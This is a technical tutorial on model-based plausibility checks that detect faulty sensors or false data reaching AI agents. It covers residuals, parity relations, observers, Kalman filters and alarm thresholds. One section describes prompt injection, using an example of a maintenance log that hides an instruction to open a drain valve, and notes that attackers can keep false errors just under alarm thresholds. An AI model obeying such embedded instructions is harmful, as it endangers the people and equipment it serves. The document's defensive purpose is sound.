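# Model-based plausibility checks for corrupted or adversarial inputs to AI agents

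## What a plausibility check is and what can corrupt an agent's inputs

A plausibility check tests whether an input agrees with what a model of the world predicts or permits. Control engineers developed such checks to find failed sensors in aircraft and chemical plants. AI agents also act on what their sensors and software tools report, so a false report can lead to a harmful action even when the agent's reasoning is sound.

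For example, an agent might run a storage tank that is 10 metres tall and has a floor area of 50 square metres. The agent has a level sensor and flow meters on the inlet and outlet pipes, and it must close the inlet when the liquid reaches 9 metres. At eight o'clock the level sensor reads 4.0 metres. Over the next hour the inlet meter records 100 cubic metres coming in and the outlet meter records 40 going out. The other 60 must still be in the tank, which should raise the level by 60/50 = 1.2 metres, to 5.2, but at nine o'clock the sensor still reads 4.0.

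An agent that looks only at the level will leave the inlet open, since 4.0 metres is well short of 9. If the flow meters are right, the tank will overflow at one in the afternoon. A simple range check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal band, would not go off all morning because 4.0 metres is an ordinary level. The agent can detect the problem only by comparing the level with the flows.

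Two industrial disasters in 2005 happened in much the same way, with people in charge instead of an AI agent. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, the gauge on a petrol tank froze at 03:05 while the tank kept filling, according to the official account of the causes, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011). The tank had three level alarms, but all three depended on the frozen gauge. A separate high-level switch didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after six. The Independent's *Broken safety gauge to blame for Buncefield fire, report concludes* (2006) put the inflow at 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the gauge was wrong by 550 cubic metres after one hour, about 9% of the tank's capacity and an hour and a half before the spill. Comparing the gauge reading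 with the inflow would have revealed the error, but this required a live inflow figure, and the control room staff had poor information about incoming fuel.

The other case is the BP refinery at Texas City, where explosions killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reported in 2007 that operators had pumped liquid into a distillation tower for over three hours while none came out. The level indicator showed the level falling. Shortly before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system displayed 7.9 feet. The operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit but not the flow into it, so it was hard to compare the two and see that the tower was filling.

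### The parts of a check

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and carries it out. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan use the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents built on language models, "models using tools in a loop." An observation is anything the agent receives that bears on the state of its environment. Nyberg and Frisk (2019), in their university textbook *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, count known control inputs as observations, along with sensor values and things a person notices. Including them is useful because an agent's own commands have predictable results. For example, if the agent closed the inlet a minute ago, the inlet meter should now read zero. A tool output, such as a database record, a web page or an account balance, is an observation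 returned by a call to software.

The world model is an explicit description of how the environment behaves and responds to actions. People can write it by hand, or a program can learn it from data. For the tank, it can be a single line stating that the change in volume equals inflow minus outflow. A language model has presumably learned that tanks fill up, but language-model agents often fail to notice false tool results. The description has to be explicit so that the check runs on every reading, whether or not the agent notices a problem.

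The check uses the model and the observations to compute a residual, a signal that stays near zero while the inputs agree with the model. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the residual must use only known signals and should not respond to ordinary disturbances. In the simplest case, the residual is the reading minus the prediction, here 4.0 − 5.2 = −1.2 metres. With perfect instruments and a perfect model, any value other than zero would mean something was wrong. Real instruments are noisy, so the designer sets a threshold, and the check raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.3 metres, the frozen sensor would set off the alarm after fifteen minutes. The check can still raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a missed alarm).

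The alarm shows only that the inputs and the model do not match. The level sensor may be stuck, the inlet meter may read too high, or the outlet meter may read too low. The tank may also have a leak, in which case all three instruments are accurate and the model is wrong to assume that liquid leaves only through the outlet. Nyberg and Frisk describe a similar case in production cars, where the engine computer estimates air flow from manifold pressure and engine speed and compares the estimate with an air-flow sensor's reading. A large gap can mean that any of the three sensors has failed or that air is leaking from the engine. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the data are true, because some false data fit the model exactly.

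### Faults, false data and hidden instructions

A fault is a corruption that nobody intended, such as a broken sensor cable or a calibration that drifts. Nyberg and Frisk sort faults by how they develop over time. An abrupt fault appears at once and stays, an incipient one grows gradually, and an intermittent one comes and goes. The Buncefield gauge had an intermittent fault, sticking on and off since maintenance work in August, four months before the explosion. Software can have faults too, such as a stale database record that lists a part as in stock after the last one has gone.

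False data planted by an attacker can look identical to a fault. Sheikhi and colleagues use "fault" for both, counting stealthy manipulation as one more source of deviation. The distinction is still useful because an attacker who knows that the threshold is 0.3 metres can choose an error of 0.25, which a stuck gauge would produce only by chance. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes two attacks on connected cars, which broadcast their position and speed to each other by radio. In the first, a driver announces a traffic jam that does not exist so that other cars turn off and leave the road clear. The second is more dangerous. A message falsely reports that one car in a tightly spaced convoy is braking, and the cars behind respond immediately and may collide.

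Prompt injection is a different sort of corruption, in which an attacker puts text where a language model will read it and the model treats the text as an order. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, which the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection, which the attacker hides in a web page, document, email or support ticket. Prompt injection works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's warning that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

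A plausibility check can miss a hidden instruction. Suppose the tank agent fetches a maintenance log that gives the correct level, flows and last inspection date, followed by an instruction to open the drain valve. Every figure agrees with the model, so every residual is near zero. The instruction is neither true nor false, so the model cannot test it. The check can help only if the attacker also makes a claim the model can test, such as that the tank is about to overflow.

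Schneier and Raghavan raise a doubt that extends beyond prompt injection. They argue that deceiving a fighter pilot's instruments took real effort because radar returns obey physics, whereas "semantic observations have no physics" and text can claim anything. Plausibility checks would be of little use to a language-model agent if this were true of everything it reads. It is true of a stranger's web page, but much less true of a great deal of ordinary tool output. A bank balance should equal the previous balance plus the transactions since, and a file that the agent saved a moment ago should still exist. People made these rules, but a world model can still contain them, and a false report can break them. How much a check can help a software agent therefore depends on how much of the agent's input follows such rules.

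### Hardware and analytical redundancy

Judging a reading implausible requires a second way to establish the same fact. In *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983) made the general point that every failure detection method relies, explicitly or implicitly, on redundancy, by which they meant relations among the measured variables.

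The obvious way to get redundancy is to add sensors. If a tank has two level sensors and they disagree, one of them has failed, but an operator can't tell which. With three, the operator can rely on the two that agree. Engineers call this hardware redundancy, and it is standard in safety-critical equipment because it is reliable. It also costs money, takes up space and adds weight, and some things, such as an entire refinery, cannot be duplicated just to provide a check. The copies also have to be independent. Buncefield's three alarms did not provide three layers of protection because they all depended on a single gauge.

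In analytical redundancy, the second estimate comes from a model. Nyberg and Frisk say it exists when there are two or more different ways to determine a variable *x* from the observations *z*, so that *x* = *f*₁(*z*) and *x* = *f*₂(*z*), and the two formulas are not just the same expression rearranged. For the tank, *f*₁ is the level sensor's reading at nine o'clock, and *f*₂ is the eight o'clock reading plus the net inflow since then divided by the floor area. A single snapshot of the level and both flows contains no redundancy, so it can't be checked this way, because the flows determine how the level changes and not what it is. The agent needs at least two level readings and the flows between them. Redundancy that depends on such a history is called temporal. Static redundancy holds at a single moment, as between pressure, engine speed and air flow in the car engine.

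The first research reports on model-based diagnosis appeared in the early 1970s, once computers could do the arithmetic while a process was running. Chemical plants and aerospace were among the earliest applications, and by 1975 there was enough work to fill *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems*. Lower cost was a large part of the appeal. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) worked on NASA's F-8, an experimental aircraft that a computer flew from the pilot's commands. Common practice was to install three sensors of each type and take a majority vote. They objected that the third sensor added almost nothing except a vote, yet had to be bought and maintained. They kept two sensors of each type and replaced the third sensor's vote with a check based on the laws of motion, which relate each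 instrument's reading to the readings of the others.

Their design compared the twin sensors directly to detect a fault, then used the model to identify which twin had failed. The model-based tests also ran periodically when the twins agreed, because two sensors mounted in the same part of an aircraft can warm up together and drift by the same amount, which comparing them cannot reveal. The method correctly identified simulated failures and failures that the team added to recorded data from a test flight. In *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*, Deckert later reported a successful flight test programme with the algorithm on board.

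Spare sensors are still useful alongside analytical redundancy. Nyberg and Frisk say that model accuracy usually limits performance, and they think a model can never replace duplicate sensors in an aircraft's innermost control loops, where the switch to a good sensor has to be immediate.

### Authentication, robust policies and text filters

A plausibility check tests whether a message's content fits the world, whereas authentication establishes who sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. A correctly signed message can still carry a false value. In North America, the security scheme for connected cars has each car sign its broadcasts with short-lived certificates. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a car with valid credentials and tampered sensors can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic test. Van der Heijden and colleagues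 treat the two defences as complementary because signatures shut out anyone without a key, while content checks are for insiders who have one.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a simple check on content. The receiving car drops a report if the sender's declared position lies beyond radio range plus a margin, or if the declared distance differs from the distance estimated from the radio signal by more than a set fraction of that estimate. The check can miss false positions in forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender and so can't estimate the distance independently.

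An agent with a robust policy chooses actions that have acceptable results even when some inputs are wrong, without checking whether they are. Control engineers call this passive fault tolerance. The tank agent could stop every fill after four hours regardless of the sensor reading, which would prevent the overflow in the example but also cut short many normal, slow fills.

Searching text for suspicious wording can catch a clumsy hidden instruction, but not a false number in a normal format, such as "4.0 metres".

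### From model to response

Building a check involves six steps, which for the tank look like this:

1. Write the model: inflow, outflow and floor area, plus whatever else moves the level, such as evaporation or a second outlet that someone forgot to draw on the plan.
2. Compute the residual each time a reading arrives.
3. Set the threshold high enough that sensor noise rarely triggers it and low enough that the alarm comes before the liquid reaches the top.
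4. Isolate the corrupted input, which takes more than the single residual used so far, since a stuck level sensor and a faulty inlet meter can produce the same one.
5. Test the check on faults and attacks introduced on purpose, and count the false alarms on clean data as well.
6. Decide on the response. Closing the inlet protects the tank, but whatever is upstream then has to put its liquid somewhere else.

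## Building the model and computing residuals

The rule "change in volume equals inflow minus outflow" is enough to model one tank. A robot, an aircraft or a chemical plant has many quantities that affect each other, and control engineers describe them all in a standard form called the state-space model. Chen (see below) repeats the observation that most of the time spent on a fault diagnosis scheme goes into understanding the process.

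The example is a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres. Each minute 0.10 cubic metres of liquid flow in and 0.04 flow out, so the level should rise by (0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.03 metres a minute. The level sensor's readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. The flow meters are exact, at least to begin with.

### The state-space model

The state, *x*, is the list of quantities that, together with the inputs to come, determine what the system does next. For the tank it is just the level. For a vehicle it would include position and velocity. Time runs in steps numbered *k*, here one minute each, and the model has two equations:

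*x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*) + *Ed*(*k*) + *F*₁*f*(*k*) + *w*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*) + *F*₂*f*(*k*) + *v*(*k*)

The upper equation describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The change depends on the known inputs *u* (the two metered flows), unmeasured disturbances *d* (rain falling into an open tank), faults *f*, and small random changes *w*, called process noise. The lower equation describes the sensor readings *y*, which depend on the state, faults and reading noise *v*.

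The capital letters are matrices, tables of fixed numbers that set how strongly one quantity affects another. For the tank, *A* = 1, because liquid already in the tank stays there. *B* = (0.5, −0.5), because each cubic metre flowing in or out raises or lowers the level by half a metre. *C* = 1, because the sensor measures the level directly. With no faults, disturbances or noise, the upper equation reduces to *x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) + 0.03.

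Designers have some choice in what they count as a disturbance and what they count as noise. Sheikhi and colleagues reserve "disturbance" for a few unknown signals that have a large effect and that the residual should not respond to at all. Noise can enter in many more places but has a limited effect, and designers usually treat it as random or bounded.

Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, shows how ordinary failures fit into *f*. If a level sensor reads 0.05 metres too high, *f* is 0.05; if it is stuck at zero, *f* is minus the true level; and if it reads 5% high, *f* is 5% of the true level. These sensor faults enter the lower equation. A leak enters the upper one, and so does an error in the inlet meter, because the model then adds liquid that never arrived. Chen makes no assumption about how *f* varies over time, so the same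 model also covers an attacker who picks a new false value at every step.

The inputs *u* should be the commands that reach the pumps and valves. The designer then doesn't have to model whatever chose those commands, as Chen points out for ordinary controllers. This helps with AI agents, because a log of an agent's commands is much easier to get than a model of its decisions. If the check has only the agent's goal, such as "hold the level at 3 metres", the model must also include the agent's behaviour, and an agent that compensates well for a fault can make the fault hard to find.

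### Two demands on a residual

Leaving noise aside, Sheikhi and colleagues state two conditions for the residual. As long as there is no fault, it must be zero for every input and disturbance. When there is a fault, it must not stay at zero, whatever the inputs and disturbances are. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. A signal that is always zero meets the first, and the raw level reading meets the second because it responds to any sensor fault.

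Their survey gives a geometric picture of this, using a system with one input *u* and one output *y* that obeys

d*y*/d*t* + *y* = *u*.

At each moment the system supplies three numbers: *u*, *y* and the rate of change d*y*/d*t*. Plot them as a point in three-dimensional space. Healthy points all satisfy the equation, so they lie on a flat plane through the origin. If *u* is 3 and *y* is 1, for example, the rate must be 2. Suppose the measured rate is 1.5. The point then lies off the plane, and the natural residual is

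*r* = d*y*/d*t* + *y* − *u* = 1.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5.

The size of *r* is proportional to the data's distance from the plane. A fault that moves the data from one point on the plane to another leaves *r* at zero, however large the fault.

Computing a rate of change from noisy readings amplifies the noise, so designers smooth the residual with a filter, which takes some time to settle after it starts. The healthy set is flat only if the system is linear. For a nonlinear system the set is curved, so a linear model is accurate near the point around which it was linearized and less accurate further away.

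A larger system has more coordinates, but the residual still measures departure from the healthy set. The main obstacle is that sensors usually measure only part of the state. To deal with this, designers can eliminate the state from the equations or estimate it.

### Parity relations: eliminating the state

Start with a few consecutive readings and leave out noise, disturbances and faults. Substituting the upper equation of the model into the lower one gives

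*y*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*)

*y*(*k*+1) = *CAx*(*k*) + *CBu*(*k*)

*y*(*k*+2) = *CA*²*x*(*k*) + *CABu*(*k*) + *CBu*(*k*+1)

and so on. The only unknown on the right is *x*(*k*), the state at the start of the window. Each new step adds equations but no new unknowns, so eventually there are more equations than unknowns, and the surplus can serve as a check.

To extract it, stack the readings into one long column *Y* and the inputs into another, *U*. With faults put back in as a column *Φ*, the equations become

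*Y* = *Ox*(*k*) + *HU* + *MΦ*.

Here *O* is the stack *C*, *CA*, *CA*², and so on, *H* collects the effects of the inputs, and *M* collects the effects of the faults. Now find a row of weights *p* for which *pO* = 0. Multiplying by *p* removes the unknown state and leaves

*r* = *p*(*Y* − *HU*) = *pMΦ*.

The middle expression contains only known quantities, so a computer can evaluate it. The expression on the right is zero when there are no faults. Engineers call this a parity relation, after the parity checks that detect errors in digital data. Chen notes that suitable weights always exist once the window has more steps than the system has state variables. The designer still has to make sure that *pM* isn't zero for the faults that matter.

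The tank has one state variable, so two readings are enough. Both contain the starting level once, which makes *O* a column of two ones, and the weights (−1, 1) cancel it. The result is the one-step residual

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *y*(*k*−1) − 0.03.

The bank-balance rule from the previous section has the same form.

A system with two state variables works the same way. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, models an electric motor whose sensors report angle and speed every 0.4 seconds. One parity relation is that the new angle equals the old angle plus 0.3297 times the old speed plus 0.0703 times the input voltage. Another is that the new speed equals 0.6703 times the old speed plus 0.3297 times the voltage. In a noise-free simulation, two residuals built from such relations cleanly separated a voltage fault from a speed-sensor fault,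 but even slight measurement noise disturbed the residuals badly. With a longer window, one fault was mistaken for the other much less often, but detection was delayed because the window took longer to fill with faulty data.

A different weakness of the tank's one-step residual is that it shows a constant sensor offset only once. Suppose the level sensor suddenly begins to read 0.05 metres too high and stays that way. In the first minute only the newer reading contains the offset, so the residual jumps to 0.05 metres. A minute later both readings contain it, so it cancels and the residual returns to zero. The difference of two noisy readings has a standard deviation of about 0.014 metres, which makes the jump about three and a half standard deviations, and the check has only one chance to detect it.

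*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) describes the same problem with an aircraft's velocity and acceleration sensors. Chow's alternative is to take one initial velocity reading, predict every later velocity from the accelerometer alone, and compare each reading with that prediction. Later velocity readings never enter the prediction, so a velocity offset stays visible in the comparison. For the tank, this open-loop residual is the difference between the level reading and the starting level plus all net inflow since, and it stays at 0.05 for as long as the offset lasts.

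The disadvantage is that every small error in the flows also stays in the prediction. An inlet meter that reads 1% high overstates the inflow by 0.001 cubic metres a minute, which raises the predicted level by 0.0005 metres a minute. This is far below the noise in the one-step residual, but in the open-loop residual it adds up to 0.03 metres in an hour and 0.05 metres in 100 minutes, when the harmless calibration error is as large as the false offset. Chow suggests restarting the prediction from time to time, though restarting from a corrupted reading would build the corruption into the new prediction.

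### Observers: estimating the state

An observer is a compromise between these. It predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The comparison is the residual:

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − predicted level

new estimate = predicted level + *L* × *r*(*k*)

*L* is the gain. If *L* = 0.2 and the estimate is correct when the 0.05 metre offset begins, the first residual is 0.05, and the observer raises its estimate by a fifth of that, 0.01. The next prediction is therefore 0.01 too high, and the residual is 0.04. The observer raises its estimate by another 0.008, and the next residual is 0.032.

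The table follows all three residuals, in metres and without noise, for an offset that begins at minute 3.

| Minute | True level | Reading | One-step residual | Open-loop residual | Observer residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0256 |

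By minute 11 the observer's residual is below 0.01, the standard deviation of a single reading. The sensor error is as large as it was at minute 3, but the estimate has moved almost all the way to the false reading. An agent that uses this estimate to control the tank is now acting on the wrong level, with a residual near zero.

The error equation in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) explains why. Let *e* be the true state minus the estimate, and let *δ* be false data added to the sensor. For the tank, leaving out noise,

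*e*(*k*+1) = (1 − *L*)*e*(*k*) − *Lδ*

*r*(*k*) = *e*(*k*) + *δ*.

The false data enter the residual directly and also affect the estimate, pushing *e* in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel when *e* = −*δ*, so *r* = 0. In general, the designer has to choose a gain that makes estimation errors decay, because otherwise an error in the initial estimate would persist. For this tank, that gain also makes the residual from a constant offset decay to zero.

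The outcome would be different if the level affected something else in the model. Suppose the outlet were an open hole, and the level lost a tenth of its height each minute. With *A* = 0.9 and the same 0.2 correction, the residual would fall from 0.05 to about 0.017 and stay there, because a tank that was really 0.05 metres fuller would drain faster, and the readings don't fall faster. In the original tank nothing depends on the level, so a constant offset looks exactly like a slightly fuller tank.

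Gustafsson found the same thing in a simulated F-16 fighter. With an alarm threshold that gave false alarms 5% of the time, a one-metre offset in the altitude sensor also raised an alarm 5% of the time, so the check could not detect the offset. The model contained no other measurement of absolute height. In Chen's model of an inverted pendulum (a rod balanced on its end), a fault in one of the three sensors produced a residual that soon returned to zero, although the fault remained. He calls a fault "strongly detectable" only if its effect on the residual persists, and no choice of observer gain made the effect of this sensor fault persist. A filter that kept a slowly fading sum of past residuals gave a satisfactory response.

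### Choosing the gain with a Kalman filter

Observers need a gain, and a Kalman filter calculates one from the sizes of the two kinds of noise. *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) sets out the standard calculation. For a single state variable such as the tank's level, let *S* be the variance of the prediction's error, *R* the variance of the reading noise and *Q* the variance of the process noise. At each step the filter

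1. sets the gain to *S*/(*S* + *R*), so that it relies more on the reading when the prediction is uncertain
2. corrects the estimate with that gain
3. reduces *S* to (1 − gain) × *S*, since the reading has added information
4. adds *Q* to get the variance of the next prediction.

The gain for this tank settles at 0.2 if the level changes that the flow meters miss have a standard deviation of about 0.0022 metres a minute. Choosing 0.2 therefore assumes that the model is about that accurate.

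If the meters were exact, *Q* would be zero and the gain would shrink to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on after the initial reading. An offset that began after an hour would still show at half its size an hour later. The filter would also correct model errors more and more slowly, which is dangerous if the meters are not actually exact.

When the model and the noise figures are right and nothing is corrupted, the Kalman residual (called the innovation) averages zero, has a known variance and is independent from one step to the next. The designer can use the known variance to set the alarm threshold. With a gain of 0.2, the tank's residual has a standard deviation of about 0.011 metres, compared with 0.014 for the one-step residual, so the jump at minute 3 stands out more clearly.

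### How parity relations and observers are related

The two constructions look different but use the same information. For the tank, a little algebra gives

observer residual now = one-step residual now + 0.8 × previous observer residual.

So the observer's residual is a fading sum of parity residuals. With a gain of 1, the sum includes no past residuals and equals the one-step residual, while with a gain of 0 it includes all of them in full and equals the open-loop residual. Chen's remedy for the pendulum, a slowly fading sum, has the same effect on the tank as a very low gain, which is to keep the onset of the offset visible for longer. None of the three residuals would ever show an offset that was already there when the check started.

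For linear systems in general, a parity relation is equivalent to a "deadbeat" observer, whose estimation error reaches exactly zero after a fixed number of steps. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, restate the broader result that every observer-based residual is the same basic residual passed through a stable filter. Gustafsson shows that the prediction errors of a Kalman filter run on a fixed window of data reduce to a residual that doesn't depend on the starting state. That makes it a parity residual by definition, and it has the least variance of all such residuals.

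The choice between parity relations and observers is therefore mostly practical. Parity relations are easy to write and audit, and they use a fixed window of recent readings, so a bad reading stops affecting the result after a few steps. Observers give the designer more freedom to balance sensitivity to noise against how long a bad reading affects the result, and a Kalman filter handles noise systematically.

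### Removing unknown disturbances

So far we have assumed that liquid enters the tank only through the inlet. If rain can also fall in, the residuals will respond to it, so they will no longer stay at zero when there is no fault, as they should. The parity method can remove a disturbance the same way it removes the unknown state. The designer looks for weights that also cancel the disturbance's contribution. Engineers call this disturbance decoupling.

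Each cancellation uses up some of the surplus equations. By Gustafsson's count, a window of *N* steps with *n*ᵧ sensors and *n*ₓ state variables provides *N* × *n*ᵧ − *n*ₓ independent residuals if every state variable influences the readings. Decoupling *n*ₔ disturbances can reduce this to *N* × (*n*ᵧ − *n*ₔ) − *n*ₓ. In the tank, ten readings from one sensor provide nine residuals. If an unmeasured inflow can take any value at any minute, no residuals remain, because some pattern of inflow would explain any sequence of readings.

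A second level sensor helps because rain affects both sensors equally, so their difference stays at zero. But the check now compares the sensors only with each other and not with the flows, so it can't detect a faulty inlet meter or an error that both level sensors share. Removing the effect of a disturbance from a residual also removes the effect of any fault that acts on the system in the same way.

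The check loses less sensitivity when more is known about the disturbance. If the tank has a small leak of unknown but constant size, subtracting the previous one-step residual from the current one cancels the leak's effect. The difference uses three readings, one of them with double weight, so the noise rises from 0.014 to 0.024 metres. The jump of 0.05 metres is then two standard deviations instead of three and a half.

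An "unknown input observer" achieves the same result by using matrices chosen so that the disturbance never affects the estimation error. This is possible only under certain conditions on the system and its sensors. All these methods require the matrix *E*, which describes where the disturbance enters. Chen warns that *E* is unknown in most practical systems and proposes estimating an approximate *E* from data. Where exact decoupling is impossible, the designer can minimise the disturbance's effect on the residual relative to the effect of the faults.

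### When the model is wrong

The model's parameters are never exactly right, even without rain or leaks. Suppose deposits on the walls have reduced the tank's floor area from 2 square metres to 1.9. The level now rises by 0.0316 metres a minute instead of 0.03, so all three residuals become nonzero although every instrument is accurate. The one-step residual is only 0.0016 metres, too small to notice. The observer residual settles at 0.008 metres. The open-loop residual grows to 0.095 metres in an hour, nearly twice the false offset it was meant to reveal.

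A non-zero residual can't be attributed to a fault without some idea of how wrong the model might be. The obvious remedy is to make the residual less sensitive to model mismatch, but Sheikhi and colleagues note that this often makes it less sensitive to faults too.

Chow recommends building residuals on the best-known parts of the model, an approach he takes from the F-8 work described earlier. The formula for how much acceleration the air produces at a given velocity is empirical and can be quite inaccurate. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity by definition, so a residual based on that relationship still works when that formula is wrong. For the tank, the reliable part is conservation of volume. Without an inlet meter, the agent could estimate the inflow from the valve's position, but that estimate would get worse as the valve wore out.

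Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, point out that when a model's parameters are uncertain, there is generally no parity relation that is exact for all their possible values. Their method takes a representative set of parameter values, works out what healthy data would look like under each, and finds the weights that come closest to cancelling all of these data sets at once. The calculation, a singular value decomposition, also ranks the resulting relations from most to least robust. The most robust relation isn't always the most useful, because a less robust one may respond very strongly to a particular failure.

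Fault-free data can also help. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a method that records the real system, or a detailed simulation of it, in normal operation and measures how much of the residual comes from model mismatch alone. An optimisation then chooses the weights that make this part as small as possible while keeping a minimum response to faults. A mismatch that never occurred in the recording can still cause a false alarm.

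The alarm threshold has to allow for any remaining error. A fixed threshold works poorly for the tank because an error in the floor area affects the residual more when the net inflow is higher. At ten times the net inflow, the observer's residual with no fault would be 0.08 metres instead of 0.008, so a threshold high enough for fast filling would be far too high for slow filling.

An adaptive threshold changes with the operating conditions. Reppa, Polycarpou and Panayiotou (2016), in *Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, define it as a bound that the residual stays within under healthy conditions, provided that the model error and the noise stay within assumed limits. Chen derives one by passing the known inputs through the same kind of filter as the residual. For the tank, suppose the engineer is sure that the floor area is between 1.9 and 2.1 square metres. The predicted rise can then be wrong by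 up to about 5.3%, and the allowance for model error is

allowance now = 0.8 × previous allowance + 0.053 × predicted rise,

with a further margin for noise. At the normal inflow the allowance settles at about 0.008 metres, and at ten times the net inflow it settles at about 0.08. When the pumps stop, it shrinks by a fifth each minute.

Such a threshold prevents false alarms from an error in the floor area, but it can also miss a real fault. For example, a false offset of 0.05 metres that begins during fast filling starts out below the threshold of 0.08 metres. If the pumps then stop, the threshold and the residual both shrink by a fifth each minute, so the residual never crosses the threshold.

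## Setting the alarm threshold

Even when every instrument works, the tank's observer residual scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.011 metres, so the designer has to decide how large a residual must be to raise an alarm. Dividing the residual by its standard deviation gives a standardised residual, *z*. A *z* of 2 means two standard deviations above zero, whether the sensor measures metres or degrees.

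### Missed corruption and false alarms

Suppose the inlet meter starts to read 4.5% too high. The model then predicts that the level will rise slightly faster than it does, and over about ten minutes the residual settles around −0.011 metres, one standard deviation below zero. Residuals are often that large when the meter is working correctly, so a single residual is not enough to detect the fault.

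The table shows how three thresholds perform once the residual has settled. It assumes that the noise follows a normal (bell-curve) distribution and that each minute's residual is independent. For example, 0.27% of healthy values then fall beyond ±3, which gives an average of one false alarm in 1/0.0027 ≈ 370 checks.

| Alarm when *z* is beyond | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to detect the faulty meter |
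|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 22 | 6 |
| ±3 | 370 | 44 |
| ±4 | 15,800 | 741 |

With one check a minute, the lowest threshold interrupts the agent with a false alarm every 22 minutes. With the highest, false alarms come only once in 11 days, but detecting the fault takes 12 hours. Changing the threshold reduces one problem only by worsening the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a test that uses more data or a better residual, which comes from a more accurate model or a less noisy sensor.

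### The chi-squared test

An agent usually has several residuals, and checking each one separately wastes information. The chi-squared test combines them into a squared distance from zero, which for independent standardised residuals is the sum of their squares. If two residuals are both 2.5, neither is beyond ±3, but their squares add up to 12.5. Healthy data exceed 11.8 only once in 370 checks, so a combined test with that threshold raises an alarm.

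If the residuals tend to move together, the test has to allow for it. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the general form

distance = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*,

where *r* is the column of raw residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each one varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two standardised residuals with a correlation of 0.5, the values 2 and 2 give a distance of 5.3, which is unremarkable. The values 2 and −2 give 16, well over the threshold, because residuals that normally rise and fall together have moved apart.

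With *m* sensors and no corruption, the squared distance averages *m* and follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* degrees of freedom. The designer picks a false-alarm rate per check and looks up the threshold that uncorrupted data would exceed at that rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.6 with one sensor, 9.2 with two and 11.3 with three. For two residuals, the designer can instead use Gustafsson's formula for the false-alarm rate, e^(−*h*²/2), where *h* is the threshold on the unsquared distance.

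### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

The chi-squared test judges each moment separately and forgets it. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero. At each check it becomes

*S* = max(0, *S* + *z* − *k*),

and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds the threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is the amount of deviation that the test forgives at every step. This sum responds only to positive deviations, so a two-sided CUSUM runs a second one with −*z* in place of *z*.

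Healthy residuals average zero, so with *k* = 0.5, *S* tends to lose half a point per check and keeps returning to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, *S* gains half a point per check on average and reaches the threshold *h* = 5 in about ten checks.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, works through an example with 15 readings. The process average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. Every reading is within 2.2 standard deviations of the original average, so a test with limits at ±3 standard deviations never raises an alarm. The CUSUM rises from 1.59 at the eighth reading to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91 at the twelfth, where it crosses the threshold.

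The same chapter compares the two tests on independent, standardised data. The figures are the average number of checks until an alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma test | Two-sided CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the three-sigma test and detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. The three-sigma test is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both. Since either test can then raise a false alarm, the combined rate can be as high as one in about 206 checks with these settings.

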